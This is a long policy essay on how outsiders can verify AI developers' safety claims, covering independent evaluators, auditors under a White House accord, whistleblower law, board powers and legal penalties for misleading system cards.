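In its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is apt in that both work on site and see far more than the public does, but their legal positions differ greatly.

Federal law lets the examiner of a US national bank inspect all of the bank's affairs and question its officers and agents under oath. A separate law makes it a crime to corruptly obstruct an examination. The bank doesn't choose the examiner and can't dismiss one for asking unwelcome questions. Banks pay fees that fund their regulator, which resembles the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. However, the fees are compulsory, and a bank can't withhold them from an examiner whose findings it dislikes.

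METR can ask for a record and, where its agreement allows, publicly report a refusal. Brinsa reports that METR's access at Anthropic exceeded METR's expectations, although the company could decline individual requests. Reporting a refusal can embarrass a company that markets itself on safety, but it gives a leader little reason to hand over a record that they expect to be far more embarrassing than the refusal.

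One disadvantage of bank examination is that examiners' reports are generally confidential, so a depositor learns less from them than a reader learns from METR. Legal powers also did not always make examiners effective, as the long delay in stopping Lincoln Savings showed. An ideal arrangement would combine an examiner's power to demand records with METR's freedom to publish its conclusions. No frontier developer has accepted both from the same evaluator.

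### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), along with a later date for standards on the companies' internal controls. They agreed to this in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) as a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump in September.

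A deadline for hiring an auditor does little to ensure that the auditor is independent. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reason to be lenient that environmental auditors in Gujarat once had. If the company also sets the scope, it can hire a respected firm to examine its computer security but not its safety claims. Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't give an auditor the powers of a bank examiner when a company refuses to cooperate.

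It is also unclear how much the new auditors will differ from the existing evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as meeting the accord, and he finds this plausible. But those assessments cover only selected questions about alignment and monitoring. Even an excellent six-week study of OpenAI's tests by Transluce could leave the company's claims about biological weapons unchecked.

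Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to give audits more force. Governments could require them from any company that wants public contracts, with stricter rules for health and defence. A separate body could set standards for AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit US-listed companies. Auditors would then have something to lose by being too lenient, as well as by being too strict.

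Until such rules exist, a company that names its auditor should publish the terms at the same time, as Transluce did for its pilot. A journalist or director can then check who approved the auditor's staff, whether company employees may speak to them privately, and what the company may remove from the report. If the company won't publish the terms, outsiders should treat the auditor's approval as weak evidence that the leaders told the truth.

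## Receiving and protecting whistleblower disclosures

An outside evaluator sees only what the company agrees to show it, but an employee may have been in the meeting where someone decided to leave out a test run. Repeating the test can't establish what leaders knew or intended, as the Volkswagen case showed. An employee can provide an email in which the chief executive asked for a run to be left out, or testify that the chief executive never heard about the omission. Tips also expose more fraud than auditors do, and they helped expose Theranos.

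### Who sees which part of a safety claim

Evaluation engineers know how many runs they made, on which model version and with what settings. They rarely attend the meetings where leaders interpret a threshold, so they can often prove that a number is wrong without knowing why the company published it. Safety reviewers know what they recommended and whether leaders overruled them. Lawyers and communications staff see successive drafts of the system card and may know who cut a warning, though perhaps not whether it was justified. Lawyers are the hardest of these witnesses to use, because their duty of confidentiality limits what they can disclose, with exceptions that vary by state.

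An investigator will therefore usually need more than one source. If the developer with the forty simulated networks omitted its run of thirty successes, an engineer might have the log of that run and someone in communications might have a draft with the sentence about it struck out, but neither could show fraud alone.

A leader can reduce the number of possible witnesses by restricting who sees the results. If each of n people who know about the omitted run has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, that chance is 87% with forty people and 19% with four. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unrealistic, because a dismissal may deter others from reporting and a colleague's report may encourage them. Developers have good reasons to restrict some results, such as those about biological weapons, but an examiner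 can still ask how many people had access and whether that number fell after a bad score.

Some safety teams are tiny. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies, reports that xAI had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025. AIWI compiled its cases from public sources and did not ask the companies to corroborate them.

The same collection includes an April 2025 disclosure about safety testing, in which anonymous insiders said that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. OpenAI replied at the time that the tested and released versions were essentially the same. Outsiders could learn from the insiders' account which record to ask for, a dated list of versions, but the account didn't show that anyone had lied.

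### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused and risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, which was 85% of his family's net worth according to AIWI. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the company backed down after media coverage.

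OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that it would drop the clause and release former employees from it unless the promise was mutual. Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to equity and was embarrassed by it. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, the agreements had bound more than 500 people, only five of whom had publicly confirmed their release. Others may have been released without announcing it.

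In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

The next month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC, the US market regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. OpenAI responded that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit process. Senator Chuck Grassley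 also wrote to Altman that year about "illegally restrictive" agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

OpenAI's current terms are looser. It told the Future of Life Institute, for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures but exempt reports inside the company and to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific agreements, where they bind both sides. A former engineer can therefore report a misstated evaluation to a regulator, but telling a newspaper could still breach a confidentiality clause.

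Under OpenAI's old agreements, the people best placed to contradict a false claim would have had to risk their savings to do it. A company can weaken a check this way without changing any test results, though the agreements don't show that OpenAI misreported any test.

Dismissals are harder to interpret. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this. Outsiders can't rule it out either, and employees considering a report may assume she was fired for speaking up.

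### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 and took on a leadership role within months. He says his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to brief the company's leaders on AI safety. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes his claim that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts.

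Neither company immediately responded to Reuters. The case is in Santa Clara County Superior Court, according to a law firm's summary, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have answered the claims publicly, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on them.

Kim's account makes this a poor example of control fraud by a chief executive. He says Musk expected xAI to carry out appropriate safety testing and that Ba flouted those directives. If so, Ba was disobeying the person in charge, though a co-founder who can dismiss a team leader might count as senior leadership himself. A bigger problem is that the suit, as Reuters describes it, accuses xAI of failing to do safety work, not of publishing false results, so Kim could win on every point without meeting the first part of the test.

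### What California law protects

California protects whistleblowers at AI developers through two overlapping laws. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from retaliating against an employee who tells a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate about something she reasonably believes breaks the law. Kim's claim appears to rest on this section, since xAI fired him before SB 53, the state's AI safety law, took effect in January 2026.

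SB 53 made this older protection more useful by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reports such a statement to the authorities is now reporting a breach of the law. According to a California Assembly analysis, a company can defend a statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. But the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the statement broke the law, so she should still be protected if her leaders turn out to have made an honest mistake.

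SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers even when no law has been broken. The provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. The danger must result from a catastrophic risk. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon.

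These protections leave out some of the most likely witnesses. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although developers often use them to test models, and staff of outside evaluators get no protection either. The rules on AI developers apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. In January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known developers that met this definition, OpenAI and xAI. Some of the rules apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and of the two only OpenAI was large.

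Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must also show officers and directors the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, but an officer or director accused in a report has no right to see that report. This exception is a rare rule for cases in which the suspect is in charge. It isn't enough by itself, because the accused executive may still employ the people who run the channel, and another officer can tell the executive what is in the report.

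An employee who sues for retaliation must show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also order a temporary halt to the retaliation. The state's fine is $10,000 per violation, which LawAI calls "meagre", so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters a rich company more.

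*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft bill under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. If the final wording covered SB 53, employees could lose legal protection for many of these reports, because that protection depends on SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements.

### One omitted run and five ways to report it

Suppose a large California developer publishes the run with six successes and omits the one with thirty. The table shows how the state's rules would probably apply to five disclosures.

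| Disclosure | Protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluation engineer tells the attorney general that the card is misleading | Yes | She reasonably believes that it breaks SB 53 |
| She tells her manager the same thing | Yes | The law covers reports to people with authority over her |
| She gives the log to a journalist | Not under these sections | They cover reports to authorities and to certain people inside the company |
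| A contractor who ran the test tells the attorney general | Probably not | The sections protect employees |
| She tells the attorney general that the company tests too little, though the card accurately describes the tests | Only if she is a covered employee and reasonably believes that the danger is catastrophic, or if the company has broken its own framework | A weak test is not a false statement |

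In the first row, the company could argue that a test of how well its model helps human hackers falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The engineer would have a stronger case if she also reported that the card misrepresents how the company followed its own safety framework, which SB 53 forbids separately. Her legal protection could depend on how she framed the same facts, which illustrates why AIWI advises insiders to see a specialist lawyer before raising a concern, even internally.

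### Europe, investors and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a wider group than California law does, including contractors, shareholders, former staff and, as LawAI notes, family members. It can also protect someone who goes to the press after internal and official channels have failed, or when the public faces an imminent danger. But each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer employed in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it even if her company sells the model in Europe.

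Two American laws protect people who report fraud on investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of companies with publicly traded shares, including those who report only to a supervisor. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) recounts how officials at first read the section so narrowly that they dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the section to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later confirmed that it also covers staff of a public company's contractors. That might help outside evaluators, but only if their employer counts as a contractor.

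The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC, and pays them 10% to 30% of what the government collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. It can apply to a private company, because lying to investors in a private share sale is also securities fraud. Dyck and colleagues' evidence on health care fraud suggests that such rewards bring more employees forward than protection alone. But neither law covers a safety claim just because it is false, so the engineer would have to connect the missing run to something investors relied on, such as a statement in a prospectus that the model was below the high-risk threshold.

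The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Grassley, would fill part of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, Congress or people in the company with authority to act. It would cover reports of a breach of federal law connected with AI, or of a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee who proved retaliation would get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

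Gitau and colleagues support the bill but criticise that phrase, because a company could call any token response "appropriate" and argue that the employee had no protection. They also object that the bill omits breaches of state law. A report that a system card broke SB 53 would qualify for protection only if it also revealed a federal violation or a mishandled danger. Both criticisms seem right. The bill also would not clearly cover an outside evaluator's staff, who might notice that a developer had reported only its favourable results.

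In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own protections. These were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, and they don't appear to have become law since.

### What companies' own policies cover

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, used evidence available by 3 June 2026 to score nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The table covers the five highest-scoring companies and the points most relevant to a dishonest leader.

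| Point | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reporting deception of evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way contact with investigators | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent person or department to receive reports | 5 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
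| Monitoring for retaliation for a year afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have almost the same average, but an employee who suspected the chief executive of hiding a test result would face quite different problems at each. Anthropic's policy covers her complaint but seems to offer no separate way to report it that bypasses the executives. OpenAI offers one, but in its survey answers it didn't list misleading outsiders about AI capabilities among the concerns its policy explicitly covers. It did list breaches of the law, which in California can include misleading safety statements, so the gap in coverage is smaller than a score of 2 suggests.

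A zero may also mean only that the researchers found no information, and a high score shows only what a company has promised. Google's scores rest largely on what it told the researchers, because its AI division has no public policy. Meta scored reasonably well, yet it obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with fines of $50,000 per breach. Meta says she broke an agreement she signed when she left.

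### What to do with a report

Whoever receives a report should first ask the source what she saw herself, what she heard from others and where the records are. The recipient should usually not ask her to gather more documents, since searching files outside her normal work can expose her and may break the law. The standards that the Future of Life Institute used call for an acknowledgement within seven days and a progress update within three months. If she receives neither, she may conclude that her report is being ignored and take it elsewhere.

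Whoever receives the disclosure should next secure the evidence before the accused learns of the inquiry. Directors can order staff to stop deleting logs, drafts and messages, and can have copies stored outside the company with hashes that would reveal later changes. An order that mentions one missing run would alert whoever deleted it, so directors should present the order as a routine request for all evaluation records from that year. A journalist can't issue such an order, but can keep the original files safe and ask the company a broad question about how many runs it made.

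Broad requests also protect the source. If only four people knew about the run, asking about it specifically would nearly identify the source. Removing her name from a memo won't help much if the company can see who opened the file. AIWI describes press reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have leaked information to reporters. Companies have a legitimate interest in finding leaks of trade secrets, but the same tool would identify a whistleblower just as well.

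The investigator then looks for records that the source didn't supply. Before obtaining the computing log, she can ask the source to predict what it will contain. If the card reports three runs and the source correctly predicts that the log will show twelve, that is much better evidence than a printout from the source. She also needs evidence of what the leaders knew, such as a message, a calendar entry or a marked-up draft.

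Nobody accused in a disclosure should choose the investigator, learn the whistleblower's name or read drafts of the findings. This may exclude the general counsel as well as the chief executive, if the company's lawyers approved the disputed safety claim. The investigator should report to directors who took no part in the claim, and needs enough technical help to interpret the evaluation logs.

Once the records are safe, the investigator should tell the accused the specific allegation and give them a fair chance to answer it. If the missing run took place on networks where someone had left the passwords in the files, she can confirm that from the log within an hour. She should record the accused's answer even if she doesn't believe it, because a later change of story would be evidence.

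### Mistaken and self-interested reports

Most employees see only part of the process, so an honest one can easily be wrong. An engineer may not know that a colleague found a fault in her run, or that the company disclosed it privately to a government institute. Suppose 5% of system cards are materially misleading, that someone reports 40% of those, and that 4% of the honest cards also attract a mistaken report. These figures are invented, but they show the problem. The chance that a report is right is

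0.05 × 0.4 ÷ (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.34.

The report has raised the probability that the card is misleading from one in twenty to about one in three, which is ample reason to investigate but weak grounds for an accusation. Suppose the log then shows unexplained extra runs. If such runs turn up with 80% of misleading cards but only 10% of honest cards that attract a report, the probability rises to about 81%.

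Whistleblowers often have a personal interest in their disclosures. Kim wants damages, filed days before SpaceX's planned share sale, and now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that argues AI is dangerous. These are reasons to look for documents, but they aren't evidence that he is lying. A source who wants a reward, or revenge on a manager, may still have an accurate log.

Whether a report is true is a separate question from whether the company punished someone for making it. A senior Google sales employee in Britain reported a manager whom the company later dismissed for gross misconduct. She then lost her job and claimed retaliation. Google denied this and said her redundancy was part of a normal restructuring. According to the Future of Life Institute, a tribunal dismissed all her claims. Similarly, a court could reject an engineer's wrongful dismissal claim even though she was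 right about the missing run.

A false accusation of fraud can end an innocent person's career, delay a useful product, and give employers an easy reason to dismiss the next whistleblower. People can avoid much of this harm by claiming only what they can prove. A journalist who has two logs but no evidence of intent can report that the company omitted a run with thirty successes, and include the company's explanation. That gives directors and regulators enough information to start asking who knew about the omission.

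## Board powers, signed statements and legal penalties

When a journalist reports that a company omitted a bad test run, its directors need to find out who knew. If they think the chief executive lied, they can stop a release or dismiss her, but they need enough evidence and support to keep the decision from being reversed. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and he returned to the job within five days.

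### OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman

The board announced Altman's dismissal on Friday 17 November. According to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*, the board said a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. The board didn't give an example. Mira Murati became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day.

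Murati supported bringing Altman back. After two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. As *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* recounts, Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. Meanwhile Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Altman returned on 21 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

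One reading is that the directors had no real power over Altman. They could vote him out, but his staff and largest investor could make the company worthless without him. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. On this reading, a chief executive who had lied about safety tests would probably have kept his job too.

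The other reading is that the directors lost because they made a grave accusation without supporting it. Employees had to choose between a leader they knew and four directors who wouldn't explain themselves, so resisting the dismissal was reasonable. Shear's demand supports this reading because the directors had chosen him. He did have an earlier connection to Altman, though, since both had been in the first group of founders at the startup incubator Y Combinator.

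The second reading seems better supported, but even if it is right, evidence might not have been enough. Staff with a share sale approaching might have dismissed even a good document as a misunderstanding. Nobody knows what would have happened if the directors had published a dated approval record that contradicted something Altman had told them. Murati's sworn but disputed account of Altman's statement about a safety review became public only in 2026.

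Before removing a chief executive they suspect of misrepresenting safety evaluations, directors should secure the records, show them to the successor, and prepare an explanation that employees can check. A narrower step, such as delaying one release while someone repeats a test, gives staff and investors less reason to revolt than a removal does.

### Who can stop a release

The Future of Life Institute found in its summer 2026 index that developers' safety frameworks sometimes leave it unclear who has the authority to make decisions. It recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also said it was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

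The table combines the institute's findings with what is generally known about who controls each company. The institute's expert panel also considered whistleblowing when it assigned the grades, so they don't measure board power alone.

| Developer | Who could stop a release against the chief executive's wishes | Main weakness | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board; a trust whose members hold no shares was set up to choose most of the directors | The trust's main power is over board seats, not individual releases | B |
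| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | It depends on what the company's staff tell it | C |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear below the parent company's board | No identified body with independent authority | C− |
| Meta | The board, in principle | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls most of the votes | D+ |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX, in principle | Elon Musk controls most of the votes, and no procedure ties a crossed threshold to a release decision | F |

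OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power, because it can halt a release under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025. That is better protection than giving the Safety Advisory Group the last word, since the advisers work for the company and its leaders could replace them. But the committee can't act on a bad result that nobody shows it. Transluce's right to take its unredacted findings directly to the committee helps, at least on the questions Transluce is studying.

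If directors at Meta or SpaceX blocked a release, the person they overruled could remove them from the board. They could still resign and say why, which would warn outsiders but might not stop the release.

Directors also have a legal reason to look for problems. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular process for monitoring food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed, because directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk so central to the business. Delaware law also governs Anthropic and OpenAI. But a court will rarely hold directors liable if they set up a reasonable reporting system and the chief executive used it to deceive them.

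### What Sarbanes-Oxley makes executives sign

Three sections of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 make it harder for a public company's leaders to claim they didn't know its accounts were false.

Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to sign every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission and its accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. They must state that they have recently evaluated those controls, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and about any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls.

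The phrase "to their knowledge" could give an executive an incentive to avoid bad news. The statement about controls removes much of that incentive, because she also certifies that she has set up a system to bring material facts to her attention. If she has told staff never to send her bad results, that statement is false even if she knows nothing about any particular result.

Section 404 requires managers to assess the controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give its own opinion on them. Section 906 adds criminal penalties for certifying a report while knowing it doesn't meet the law's requirements. The maximum is a $1 million fine and ten years in prison, rising to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification was wilful.

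Research on these rules is only mildly encouraging. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied the summer of 2002, when the SEC ordered the heads of large American companies to swear to their accounts. Share prices barely reacted to whether they signed on time, so investors seem to have learned little from the signatures. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies flattered their earnings less through accounting judgments and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The Enron and WorldCom scandals and the collapse of Arthur Andersen happened at about the same time, so nobody can attribute either change to the signatures alone.

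The same substitution could happen in AI safety. A leader who has to certify that the system card includes every test the developer ran might order fewer or easier tests. Her certificate would be true, but nobody would learn how dangerous the model was.

Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion, but he said they had hidden it from him. A jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. In 2009, an Alabama judge in a shareholders' civil suit found him responsible and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion. Even when an executive has signed a report, prosecutors must still convince a jury that the executive knew it was false.

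### What a signed safety statement would need to contain

A chief executive could sign "I believe this model is below the high-risk threshold" with little risk, because it is very hard to prove that someone doesn't hold a belief. A useful statement would contain facts that an investigator could check:

1. The exact version of the model that staff tested, identified by a hash, and whether the company is releasing the same version.
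2. The number of runs that staff started, and the reason for leaving any of them out of the system card.
3. The date on which the company decided what results would cross the threshold, and any later change.
4. The safety advisers' first and final recommendations, and whether leaders followed them.
5. Any material result that the board or an outside evaluator asked for and did not receive.
6. Any attempt that the signer knows of to delete, alter or withhold a result, however small.

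The chief executive should also certify that staff can send unwelcome results to her and the board committee without a manager's approval. If the developer with the forty simulated networks had omitted its run of thirty successes, the second item would be false, whatever she believed about the run.

She would probably first ask the head of testing and other managers to sign similar statements, as many public companies do for their accounts. The managers' statements would help her find mistakes and create more witnesses, but they would also give her someone to blame. Investigators should therefore compare what the managers signed with what they told her in messages and meetings.

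California considered a certificate of this kind. The April 2024 text in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to sign a yearly certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The governor vetoed the bill that September. Yearly certificates would have been too infrequent for companies that release several models a year, and a general promise of compliance is harder to disprove than a count of runs.

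### The White House accord has controls but no signature

The White House accord borrows much of the structure of financial controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers. Companies should run internal controls to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an independent outsider to assess them. An independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

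The six companies must have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. They are due to hire their auditors and publish a roadmap for the controls a month earlier. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

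The board committee is the most promising part of the accord, because it lets internal testers and outside auditors reach directors without going through the chief executive. An employee could tell the committee about a test run missing from the system card before the card is published. How well this works will depend on details the accord leaves open, such as whether testers can speak to directors without a manager in the room and whether directors can order a re-test.

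The accord doesn't require anyone to certify that the controls work or that a safety claim is true, and it creates no penalty. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other". Competitors have the expertise to spot an implausible claim, but they can't demand each other's test logs. They may also prefer not to challenge one another, since a dispute would invite scrutiny of their own claims.

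### Which laws punish a false safety claim

Several laws can apply to a false safety claim, and they differ in what the accuser has to prove. The table describes their status as of early December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | What the accuser must prove | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | A materially false or misleading statement that wasn't both made in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | In force |
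| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A false statement in connection with the disclosures the act requires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | An intentional or negligent breach, or misleading information given to the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
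| State consumer law | Most companies that sell to the public | A deceptive statement, often without proof of intent | Varies; $2,500 per violation in suits by California officials | In force; several suits pending |
| Securities Act, section 11 | A company selling shares under a registration statement, its directors and others who signed | A material falsehood or omission in the document | Investors' losses, up to the offering price | Applies once the registration takes effect |
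| Securities fraud rules | Anyone who deceives investors, including at private companies | A material deception, made knowingly or recklessly | Damages and fines; up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations | In force |

The ban on false statements in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) extends beyond system cards, so it could cover a false statement in an interview or a letter to a customer. A defence requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a leader who sincerely believed an absurd interpretation of an evaluation would still have broken the law. California can therefore win without proving that leaders knew the statement was false, which is the second part of the test for control fraud.

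SB 53 also creates records that investigators can use to check whether a developer changed a threshold just after a bad result. Before or when a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how far outsiders were involved. If it redacts something, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If it makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

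The penalties are much weaker than the ban. Only the attorney general can seek them, and they fall on the company, not the executive who lied. They apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

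Of the laws written for AI, the EU's has the largest fines, at up to 3% of revenue, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. Misleading the Commission in response to a formal request is an offence, but publishing a false system card isn't automatically one. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter send regulators a report on the risks of each of their most capable models, which regulators can compare with the public card. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies another way.

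Small fines under consumer law can add up to large penalties, because courts can count every misleading leaflet or advertisement as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading material about the risks of its pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The company said it had communicated the risks properly. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a court would treat a false card seen by a million people as one violation or many.

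The suits that at least eight states have brought against OpenAI could test how consumer law applies to claims about safety testing. A private suit that the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other groups filed in California in November 2026 is less likely to do so. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* makes the unproven allegation that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX are building dangerous systems that they can't control. It relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about catastrophe, so it is nearly the opposite of an accusation that they hid the danger.

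### Safety claims in a prospectus

Anthropic and SpaceX have both filed for public offerings, which makes their safety claims riskier for the people who sign them. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and most of the directors must sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus for investors. If it includes a material falsehood, investors who bought the shares can sue without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. Directors and executives can defend themselves by showing they investigated reasonably, but the company can't use that defence.

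A claim such as "below the threshold" is partly an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that view. Thirty successes on forty simulated networks could be such a fact.

Anthropic's filings show how a prospectus can reveal more than a system card. On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its doubts about how Anthropic had described the pace of its research, the company amended its prospectus to say that it had met a threshold concerning AI that doubles the pace of progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though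 this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The difference isn't evidence of deception, but it is a reason for an examiner to read both documents.

Once a newly public company starts filing regular reports, its chief executive must certify them under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. This requirement doesn't cover system cards. But if an annual report repeats a false safety claim that matters to investors, the chief executive will have signed a statement that the report contains no material falsehood.

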